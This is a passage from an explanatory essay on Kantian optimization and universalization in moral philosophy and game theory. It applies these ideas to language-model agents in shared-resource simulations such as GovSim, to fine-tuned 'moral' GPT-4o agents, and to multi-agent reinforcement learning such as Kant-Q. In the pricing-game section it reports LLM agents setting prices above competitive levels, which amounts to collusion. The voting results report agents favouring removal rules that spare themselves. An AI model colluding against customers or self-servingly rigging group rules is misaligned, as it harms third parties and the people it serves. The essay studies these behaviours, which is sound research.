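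Laslier connects universalizing to maximizing the total through uncertainty about roles. Suppose people with degree of morality κ choose a rule for both roles before learning which one they will have. Laslier proves that any equilibrium they reach is also an equilibrium among altruists who know their roles and give the other player's payoff a weight of κ. When κ is 1, these altruists weigh both payoffs equally. People who universalize for selfish reasons thus act as if they cared about others, because they could have ended up in the other role.

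The reverse does not hold. In one of Laslier's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 2.5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Altruists with a weight of 0.3 can sustain cooperation, since cooperating gives them 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 and defecting would give them 2.5. Moralists with a κ of 0.3 cannot, because they also consider defecting in both roles at once, which would give them 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.05, slightly more than the 2 from cooperating.

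### Parfit's attempt to unite the traditions

If the two views agree this often, perhaps the choice between them is a false one. Derek Parfit argued for something like this in *On What Matters* (2011), which tries to show that the best versions of Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and contractualism support the same principles. (Contractualism bases morality on principles that people could agree to or could not reasonably reject.)

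Parfit first argued that Kant should not have tested maxims. An egoist whose only maxim is "do whatever is best for me" could not will that everyone act on it, so Kant's formula seems to condemn everything the egoist does, including putting on a warm coat and repaying a debt to protect a reputation. *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (Hoesch and Sticker, 2021) re-examines this objection. Roemer's theory avoids it because the theory assesses actions, not maxims, so a Nash player who chooses high in Hi-Lo has done what a Kantian would do, whatever the player's reason.

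Parfit's replacement, which he called Kantian contractualism, is that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. He then reasoned roughly as follows:

- Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
- Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose these principles.
- Nobody has personal reasons strong enough to make choosing them irrational.
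- No significantly different principles are ones that everyone could rationally choose, because some people would have to bear burdens without enough impartial reason to do so.
- Everyone ought therefore to follow the principles that would make things go best, which is what rule consequentialists say.

Parfit's argument depends most on its third step. Suppose things go best in the unequal contribution game when the total payoff is largest. Moving from the Nash equilibrium to contributions of 5 each would lower player 1's payoff by 7 and raise player 2's by 15.5. Parfit could say that player 1 may rationally accept this loss because player 2 gains more, even if refusing would also be rational. Roemer's player 1 has no such reason, because only player 1's own payoff counts. So even if Parfit's argument succeeds for Kantian ethics, it does not extend to Kantian optimization.

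Many Kantians would not accept it for Kant either. Barbara Herman, a Kant scholar whose commentary appears in Parfit's second volume, called Parfit's project "a mismatch of methods". She argues that Kant's account of willing cannot be separated from his account of value, and that Parfit replaces both with judgments about which outcomes people have reason to want.

### When only some people follow the rule

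In both rule consequentialism and Kantian optimization, people choose a rule by imagining a world in which people follow it, then apply it in a world where many do not. *Maxim and Principle Contractualism* describes a general form of this problem, from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski, in which some great good will come about if at least a certain percentage of people do A, but doing A is counterproductive if fewer do.

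Suppose a village of 100 people can hold back a flood if at least 80 stay to pile up sandbags. With fewer, the wall breaks and those who stayed need rescuing. The best rule for everyone to follow is to stay. But if only 50 people follow it, they save nothing and put their rescuers in danger.

Many of the games Roemer studies are less exposed to this problem because they have no such threshold. He told Phenomenal World that when Kantians optimize only among themselves, the outcome departs from efficiency roughly in proportion to the number of Nash players. In the contribution game, a lone Kantian giving 2 to a free-rider raises the total payoff, so a utilitarian would see no harm in it.

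Hooker responds by assuming that about 90% of people accept the code, so that it needs rules for dealing with those who don't. This does not help the village, since the wall would hold with 90 people. Hooker also includes a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules. That rule would require the 50 villagers to leave, but it does not protect against losses too small to count as disasters.

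Another reply is to make the rule conditional: stay if at least 79 others will, and otherwise leave. Nobody who follows this rule stays behind a failing wall. But everyone may expect the others to leave, in which case they all leave and the village floods, even though they all followed the rule. Regan's cooperators avoid this by first finding out who else is willing to stay.

Parfit found a further problem with conditional rules. One such rule forbids violence unless someone else has been violent, in which case it requires people to kill as many others as they can. If everyone followed this rule, nobody would ever be violent, so the requirement to kill would never apply. Considering only full compliance therefore cannot reveal what is wrong with the rule. Parfit proposed asking whether people could will that any number of people follow the rule, rather than only everyone. The philosopher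 Michael Ridge suggested averaging a rule's results over all levels of acceptance.

Parfit's point also weakens the defence that Sloev and Lianos's Kantian could happily see everyone give 2 to fellow Kantians and 1 to Nash players. She could say the same of giving 2 to Kantians and nothing to Nash players, since in a world of Kantians the second half would never apply. Universalizing over such a world therefore does not settle how she should treat Nash players. Against an actual Nash player, giving nothing would earn her 1, whereas giving 1 would earn her 1.5. If she instead considers following the policy alone, giving Nash players 1 is best for her own payoff, while giving them 2 is best for the total payoff.

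### What depends on the label

The name "Kantian" matters most when a group's cooperation affects outsiders. Suppose two firms have no costs and can sell their combined output at a price of 12 minus the number of units. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If each instead produces the amount it would like both to produce, each makes 3 units and earns 18, an arrangement economists would call a cartel. The firms together gain 4, but their customers lose 14, because the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay falls from 32 to 18. A rule consequentialist would condemn the agreement because the customers' losses count too. Kant's ethics also gives the customers standing whether or not they are players. Kantian optimization endorses the cartel unless someone includes the customers in the game. Participants in the tour-boat study were closer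 to the rule consequentialist on this point, because they considered harm to the fishermen that the boat owner did not share.

The theories also give people different reasons to comply. Kant's agent has a duty to comply whether or not doing so benefits them. A utilitarian in the contribution game wants the largest total payoff, and lowering their contribution from 2 to 1 would reduce that total by 0.5. Critics of rule utilitarianism, following the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, ask why someone who cares about welfare should obey a rule when breaking it would do more good, for example when one more fishing hook would harm nobody. Roemer's player faces a similar question even in the contribution game, because the payoffs that make 2 the best common action also reward a player for giving less.

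Finally, the theories differ on when a person may claim an exception. Gold borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which two people are cut off during a phone call. If both call back, both get an engaged signal, and if neither does, they stay disconnected. The rule "call back if you made the original call" solves the problem, and both can follow it. But Gold warns that a theorist with enough freedom to redescribe actions can fit a rule to any behaviour after the fact.

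A detailed rule can still be universal. Tomasik's *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative* quotes R. M. Hare, who argued that consequentialism is compatible with Kant's principle, as saying that moral principles need not be as simple and general as Kant seems to have thought. Kant's test limits tailor-made exceptions because it applies to the maxim on which a person really acts, so a liar cannot escape it by adding the date and place to the description. Hooker's rule consequentialism limits them by counting the difficulty of teaching a complicated code against that code. Kantian optimization has no limit of its own, because the definition of the game already settles which actions count as "the same" before anyone universalizes.

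## Language-model agents prompted or trained to universalize

Large language models can discuss the question "What if everyone did that?", but it is less clear whether they act on the answer. Researchers have tried to make them do so by adding a sentence to the prompt and by fine-tuning models on the choices a universalizing agent would make.

### A lake shared by five agents

The best-known test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, normally all running on the same model, fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. A run lasts up to 12 months, and each agent is instructed to earn as much as possible in the long run.

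The agents that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained with Kant-Q each catch 10 tons of fish a month from a shared lake. The 50 tons left behind grow back to 100, and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If each agent caught 20 tons in the first month, the lake would be empty and nobody would get any more.

A single greedy agent does less damage. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, the stock recovers only to 80 tons, and the group has to cut its total catch from 50 tons to 30 for a month to restore it. If they share the cut equally, the greedy agent gains 6 tons overall and each of the others loses 4.

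Piatti and colleagues also wrote two other versions with the same mathematics, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river. Most of the models they tested, which were current in early 2024, destroyed the resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs across the three versions.

### One added sentence

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, they wrote that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". F is the sustainable limit, which the simulation recalculates every month. When the lake is full, each agent's share of that limit is 10 tons.

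On average, the sentence lengthened survival by 4 months and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units. Because the maximum catch is 120 units, this raised efficiency by 24 percentage points. These gains varied widely between models and between versions of the game, as the number of months survived without and with the sentence shows.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
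| **Llama-2-13B** | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| **Mixtral-8x7B** | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| **Llama-3-70B** | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| **Qwen-110B** | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| **GPT-4o** | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. The models also tested in the original study passed or failed as before. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, lasted 12 months without the universalization sentence. GPT-4o-mini, also new to the test, lasted 1 month without the sentence and 12 with it.

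### A principle or a number?

The sentence describes what happens if everyone acts alike, but it also supplies F, the answer to a calculation that many of these models got wrong. A model that simply treated F as a quota would therefore do as well as one that universalized. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch outside the group simulation, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. A model's scores on this and three related tests correlated closely with how long its resource lasted.

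Some of the results look like quota-following. With the universalization sentence, every GPT-4o-mini agent in the reproduction caught exactly 10 tons every month. GPT-4o agents kept the lake alive without the sentence, but each caught only about 6 tons a month. With it, they caught almost 10, so for GPT-4o the sentence worked as permission to fish more. A Kantian player would also choose 10, because it is the best common catch, so these results are consistent with both quota-following and universalization.

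The sentence also gives an agent no reason to hold back if it expects the others to hold back. The agent could agree that the fish stock will shrink if everyone takes more than 10 tons and still take 20. Its restraint must come from elsewhere, such as the goal of long-run income or a cooperative habit from its training.

Two further conditions would help to separate the explanations. One group of agents could learn that the lake sustains a catch of 50 tons, with no mention of everyone doing the same thing. In another group, each agent could consider what would happen if everyone caught as much as it plans to, without learning the sustainable catch. Neither Piatti and colleagues nor Curvo and colleagues report such a comparison. Levine and colleagues' first lake experiment with human participants avoided the problem, because everyone learned the threshold and only the number of people who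 wanted the hook changed.

Poor arithmetic does not explain every failure. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where agents must remove trash as it builds up, a game designed to have the same mathematical structure as the fishery. Eight models that had failed at the lake also played this version, and five of them kept the house habitable for all 12 months in every run, without the added sentence. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns removing the trash, but they had not discussed taking turns fishing.

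### Newer models without the sentence

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, on a harsher fishery. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. With no universalization sentence in the prompt, at least one agent was still fishing after 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, and no agent starved in 52.5%. Most of the models tested are the smaller ones in their makers' ranges, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

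Rehm was mainly interested in letting agents write and vote on laws. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75% with laws, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed five agents, the share was 2.5% with laws and zero without them.

The votes are an indirect test of universalization. Agents often proposed impersonal rules for removing members, and a preview then showed whom the rule would remove. For seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own rule when it removed them than when it removed someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B agents supported their own rules 85% of the time when the rule removed another agent and 3% when it removed them. An agent that had universalized the rule would have considered both being removed and being spared before proposing it.

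Rehm also found that one sentence of framing could change the share of agents accepting their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A large effect from one sentence, as in GovSim, is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted a principle. However, *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models divided into egoists and altruists in a different social dilemma, and that this division persisted under every prompt tested.

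Agents can also find a good joint plan without the universalization sentence. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed that sentence and the discussions from GovSim. Agents that predicted and responded to one another's catches had a total gain of 207. The total rose to 400 when each agent instead worked out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, and took its own part. This second approach is closer to team reasoning than to choosing a common action.

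### Training a model to be homo moralis

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) built universalization into the model itself. Lu and colleagues first had GPT-4o play the 18 games from van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment. It cooperated far more than the human participants, but its choices barely changed with the payoffs. It cooperated often whether the prompt described it as balancing self-interest with Kantian universalizability or as purely self-interested. These prompts named a principle and left the calculation to the model, unlike GovSim's sentence.

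Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, one to be selfish and the other to be a homo moralis with a κ of 0.5, by training each one further on 400 examples. Each example contained a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs that varied between examples, a step-by-step calculation, and the best strategy for an agent with the same expectations about opponents that van Leeuwen and Alger's participants had about one another.

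In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 81, mutual defection gives each 38, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 34. On average, those participants expected 28% of second players to return cooperation and 11% to cooperate after a defection. With these beliefs, a selfish first player cooperates, expecting 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 43.7 from defecting. As second player, the same agent responds to cooperation by defecting, to get 90 instead of 81. A homo moralis with a κ of 0.5 would return cooperation. Players would each get 81 if everyone cooperated first and returned cooperation, but would average 62 if everyone cooperated first and then defected on cooperators.

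The next table shows behaviour in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas and the motives that Lu and colleagues estimated from all 18 games.

| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates first** | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| **Returns cooperation** | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Cooperates after defection** | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| **Estimated κ** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
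| **Dislike of being ahead** | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The untrained model almost always cooperates even though its κ is close to zero, so a high rate of cooperation is poor evidence of universalization in machines, as it is in people. Training moved the moral version's κ most of the way to its target of 0.5, but the selfish version's κ also rose, despite a target of zero. The moral version's choices still showed an aversion to being ahead, which was not in its training examples.

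The trained agents departed further from the theory in the ultimatum games. A selfish player and a homo moralis should both accept the low offer, even in the most unequal game. There, the moral version accepted 2% of the time and the selfish version never did, while the untrained model accepted 54% of the time. Both versions had learned something about Prisoner's Dilemmas that did not carry over to this game.

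### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Lu and colleagues next tried the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. All three models always answered that the car should swerve to save ten pedestrians, even if this killed one passenger, while about three-quarters of people gave that answer. The models differed more when asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to buy a car that saves the most lives.

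| Passenger besides the buyer | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Co-worker** | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| **Family member** | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the moral version's steadiness as a Kantian rule that treats everyone alike. But the untrained model was nearly as steady, so the moral training may have added little. The selfish version is also hard to interpret, because its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers was zero, yet a buyer who wanted to protect a relative should want that car.

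### Two firms setting prices

In the last of these tests, two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each unit costs 1 to make. In a single round, the Nash price is 1.47 and the price that maximizes the agents' joint profit is 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

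| Pair | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Two untrained GPT-4o agents** | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| **Two selfish agents** | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| **Two moral agents** | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Two moral agents set the lowest prices under both prompts. Lu and colleagues suggest that such training could reduce the risk of collusion and consider prices below the Nash level consistent with Kantian preferences.

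The homo moralis formula predicts the opposite if the players are the two firms and their payoffs are profits. A firm that asks "What if we both charged this?" wants the price that maximizes joint profit, like the cartel in the previous section. Under Lu and colleagues' demand formula, two firms with a κ of 0.5 would each charge about 1.71 in a single round, well above the selfish price of 1.47. The moral agents charged less than 1.71 under both prompts. Perhaps they were also considering the customers or had acquired a general preference for moderation, but neither follows from the utility function behind their training. The experiment is small, with only three runs for each pair and prompt.

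### Large groups and models that reason

GovSim has five agents, but a popular AI assistant may share a resource with thousands of others. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made large groups practical to study by having each model describe a strategy once and then turn it into a program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote some strategies from prompts with words such as "altruistic" or "collective" and others from prompts with words such as "selfish". The first kind of prompt encourages concern for the group but does not mention universalization.

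Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows the final populations, with welfare measured from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public good** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
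| **Preventing a disaster** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Common-pool resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, the group's contributions are doubled and shared equally. Someone who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A contributor therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group, although in both groups contributing is the best action if everyone acts the same way. Some small groups also happen to consist entirely of cooperators, who do well enough that others imitate them.

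Only half the group needs to contribute to prevent the disaster, and any further contributions are wasted. The strategies written for collective-minded users often contributed too much. A better plan would give players different roles, but players have trouble assigning roles when they cannot communicate.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made it harder for agents to rely on a ready-made limit by not telling them how catches lead to payoffs. The agents had to learn this from experience. They proposed norms in their own words, voted on them, and could pay to punish others. Gupta and colleagues found that societies of different models differed systematically in how well they formed norms and sustained cooperation.

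More reasoning does not reliably make models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game in which agents could join an institution that punishes free-riders at a cost. Models trained to reason before answering cooperated less than conventional ones. Lu and colleagues also found that two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in van Leeuwen and Alger's games, except by accepting offers. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when doing so costs them nothing.

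Rehm's results suggest the opposite. When the lake could not feed everyone, extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, in every case because the agents removed some members. Differences between the games may explain this. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that maximizes its own payoff will defect if it reasons correctly. In a fishery, the same model may lose future income if it overfishes. Reasoning can help an agent identify the best common action in both games, but self-interest does not support that action in every game.

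### Newcomers and mixed groups

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a cooperative group could withstand a free-rider. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth arrived with instructions to make money, take risks and ignore the future of the lake. Across the three versions of GovSim, average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6 and the average total catch from 66 units to 35. The fishery survived in every run, but the pasture never lasted the full year.

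In one successful run, the newcomer caught a lot at first and then cut back after the others talked to it. This is evidence for the effect of discussion more than of universalization, since the test did not use the universalization sentence. The original agents' instructions also described them as caring about their village, which may have made them more cooperative.

Curvo and colleagues mixed models in the fishery, again without the sentence.

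| Group | Average months survived |
|---|---|
| **4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini** | 12 |
| **3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini** | 6.3 |
| **2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini** | 1 |
| **1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini** | 1.3 |
| **4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini** | 3.7 |

GPT-4o-mini often adopted a sustainable catch after talking to the stronger agents, but the first discussion comes after the first harvest. With three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake had usually collapsed by then. The last row suggests that even a large cooperative majority is not always enough, since GPT-4-turbo sustains the lake on its own but failed in all three runs with a single weaker partner.

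Lu and colleagues' moral agents also did not keep their prices low when paired with selfish agents. Under the long-run profit prompt, the moral agent in a mixed pair charged 1.68 and the selfish one 1.66, while two moral agents charged 1.64. The moral agent tended to settle on a price and stay there, which made it easier for the selfish agent to keep its own price high.

In Willis and colleagues' simulations, all three models competed in the same population, so the decline of cooperation in large groups holds for mixed models. The benefit of GovSim's universalization sentence has so far been shown only for identical agents that all receive it and have equal rights to the fish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) instead gives one agent the power to take everything the others leave, so a warning about what happens "if everyone" takes too much is of little use to the agents without that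 power.

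## Learning one policy for all agents in reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues trained their moral agents on worked examples of what a universalizing player would do. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns from rewards, which are numbers it receives after acting. It gradually learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the world.

A standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. After each step, the agent moves the entry it has just used part of the way towards

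r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, so that it keeps exploring.

When two independent Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each treats the other as part of its environment. Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the partner does, so both learn to defect and each ends up with a payoff of 1. As each agent defects more often, the other's rewards fall, but nothing in the method links that fall to the change both are making.

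In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trace this result to 1996 experiments with small neural networks and find it in language models too. They trained several open models on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B, and on two games about dividing items. The models tended to cooperate at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average rewards to the level of greedy play in all three games.

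### Sharing parameters, self-play and common policies

Designers can make learning agents alike in several ways, most of which do not involve universalization. With parameter sharing, several agents use the same neural network, which saves memory and lets them pool their experience. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such agents cannot learn different policies unless the network's input also identifies the agent. With language models, a prompt can identify the agent. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) describes systems in which one model plays every role in a group.

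Sharing one policy among agents is mostly an engineering choice. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems in a group where three agents answer and a fourth combines their answers. The group's best score was 46.5% with one shared policy and 50.9% with a separate policy for each role. Every agent received the same reward, so none could gain by defecting.

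In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself. This sounds close to asking "What if we both did this?", but the usual calculation holds the copy's behaviour fixed. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1 expects

1 − p + 4q − pq.

A self-play learner follows the derivative of this with respect to p, holding q fixed. That derivative is −(1 + q), which is always negative, so the learner cooperates less. Its copy does the same, and this continues until both always defect.

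A learner that optimizes a common policy sets q equal to p before calculating how to improve. The expected payoff becomes 1 + 3p − p², which rises at the rate 3 − 2p until both players always cooperate. When both cooperate half the time, the self-play learner calculates that a slight increase in cooperation lowers its payoff at the rate of 1.5, while the common-policy learner calculates that it raises the payoff at the rate of 2. Only the common-policy calculation is Kantian, because it measures what happens when both players make the same change.

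If each agent's reward is its own payoff, sharing a network does not change the self-play result, because both agents' updates still push the shared policy towards defection. If each agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs, their updates to the shared policy add up to 2(3 − 2p), twice the common-policy rate. Combining a shared policy with a pooled reward therefore optimizes the common policy in a symmetric game, but using only one of them does not.

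Even with the right objective, a learner that improves in small steps can settle on a worse policy. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 8, 0, 10 and 6, the common-policy payoff is 6 − 2p + 4p², which falls until p reaches 1/4 and rises after that. A learner that starts below 1/4 will settle on mutual defection and earn 6, although mutual cooperation would earn 8.

Self-play can also lead to cooperation if the agents remember earlier rounds. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study two players who share a Q-table and remember the previous round. Always defecting is a stable outcome, and it is the only one if the players choose at random while they learn. But with little exploration and suitably high starting Q-values, the players can move from always defecting to a policy called Pavlov, under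 which each player cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise.

Pavlov is stable only if γ exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by how much more a player gets from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. With the payoffs from the first section, that ratio is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which γ cannot exceed. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, γ would only need to exceed 1/2. When Pavlov is stable, the players cooperate because defecting leads to a round of mutual defection. This is the usual threat of punishment in a repeated game, and it does not depend on universalization.

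Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, show the same contrast in populations so large that no individual noticeably affects the rest. Their learner keeps a Q-table and a running estimate of the population's behaviour. If the estimate changes slowly, the learner optimizes against an almost fixed population and approaches a Nash equilibrium. If the estimate changes quickly, it follows each change in the learner's policy, and the learner approaches the policy that is best when everyone adopts it. In a version of the contribution game where the population's average contribution replaces the partner's, the learner would approach a contribution of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Kordonis (2016), in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, describes an intermediate case, where each player imagines belonging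 to a group whose members must all follow the same strategy.

### Common strategies in teams

Teammates who all receive the same payoff have no incentive to defect, but they still have to coordinate. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

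Universalizing alone cannot break the tie between the nine better levers. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of them and score 1 with their training partner. But two agents from separate training runs will probably have settled on different levers, and they score only 1/9 on average.

Other-Play trains each agent with a partner whose labels for equivalent actions are randomly shuffled. Because the shuffling makes a label like "the third lever" unreliable, the agent learns to pull the lever it can identify by its reward of 0.9. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should all agree to use, so the designers are universalizing over ways of learning rather than single actions.

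"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination tests its method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Agents trained with a leading self-play method scored about 24 with their training partners and 2.5 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.8 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent.

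Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, later showed that Other-Play does not fully solve the zero-shot coordination problem it was designed for. Several incompatible policies can tie for best by its standard, and separate training runs may arrive at different ones. Adding a tie-breaking rule fixes this, but Treutlein and colleagues note that the aim was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

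*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that when all members of a team use the best common strategy, no member can raise the team's payoff by changing strategy alone. The result also holds for a common strategy that is merely better than similar ones. Suppose one member could raise the team's payoff by switching to some action. If every member instead became very slightly more likely to take that action, usually nobody's choice would change, occasionally one member's would, and very rarely more than one member's would. The team would gain on average, so the original common strategy could not have been better than all similar ones.

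Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis that can each serve one of two groups of passengers. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both serve the same group. If both taxis must use the same strategy, the best one is to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because either choice earns the same average when the other taxi tosses a coin.

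The arrangement is still unstable. If one taxi goes to the workers 60% of the time, the other does best by always going to the people heading home, which raises the average to 1.6. The first taxi should then always go to the workers, which raises the average to 2, but the taxis no longer share a strategy. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain games with special ties, the best common strategy is stable under small joint changes exactly when it involves no randomizing. They also searched for the best common strategies in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. The strategies they found were unstable in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the games' size.

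These results are reassuring for a team, but they do not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where either player gains by deviating from the best common policy.

### How Kant-Q learns

Kant-Q, the algorithm that Bharadwaj and colleagues propose, builds the Kantian question into Q-learning. It applies to symmetric games in which the situation can change from round to round. Each agent follows these steps:

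1. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and each common action. An entry for "cooperate" estimates the agent's future reward if everyone cooperates now and everyone then follows the best common policy.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest entry in the current state, and sometimes a random one.
3. It observes its own reward, the next state and a single yes-or-no signal, which indicates whether all agents took the same action.
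4. If they did, it updates the entry for that action with the ordinary Q-learning formula. If they did not, it leaves the table as it was.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, the entry for cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, the value of cooperating forever. The entry for defecting approaches 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, the value of one round of mutual defection followed by cooperation. The agent may sometimes get 5 by defecting on a cooperator, but it discards those rounds.

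Two older algorithms, Nash-Q and Friend-Q, also adapt Q-learning to games, and both learn to defect here. Nash-Q searches for a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only one. A Friend-Q agent searches for the combination of everyone's actions that is best for itself, assuming the others will help it. That combination is to defect while the partner cooperates, so both agents defect. Kant-Q also searches for the best combination, but only among those in which everyone acts alike.

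An agent that ignores unmatched rounds is doing ordinary Q-learning on a problem in which a single decision-maker chooses everyone's action. In a matched round, the agent's expected reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and the common action. The other agents' learning affects how often the agent updates its table, but not the values it is estimating.

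This lets Bharadwaj and colleagues use a standard theorem from 1994 to show that all the agents' tables converge to the same values with probability 1, if every entry receives enough updates and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. The policy that takes the action with the highest entry in each state is then a simple Kantian equilibrium, a deterministic common policy that no agent would want everyone to exchange for another. If every state has a single best common action, the agents' preferred actions also settle on it after a finite time. If two actions tie, small errors in the tables can keep the agents choosing differently forever.

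### Waiting for everyone to match

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bharadwaj and colleagues let two agents explore independently for 300,000 steps, choosing actions at random half the time. Kant-Q learned to always cooperate in all five runs, while independent Q-learners and Friend-Q learned to always defect. Q-learners that received the average of both payoffs also cooperated, because averaging makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

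Matches become rarer as the number of agents or actions grows. If each agent explores half the time and has eight actions, the chance that it takes a particular action it does not currently favour is 1/16. Five agents all take that action at once about once in a million visits to a state.

Bharadwaj and colleagues solve this with shared exploration. Before training, the agents agree on a starting number for their random number generators, so that they all take the same random action at every step. After a fixed training period, the agents stop exploring and follow their tables. For a given fishery, the number of steps that guarantees success grows very slowly with the number of agents.

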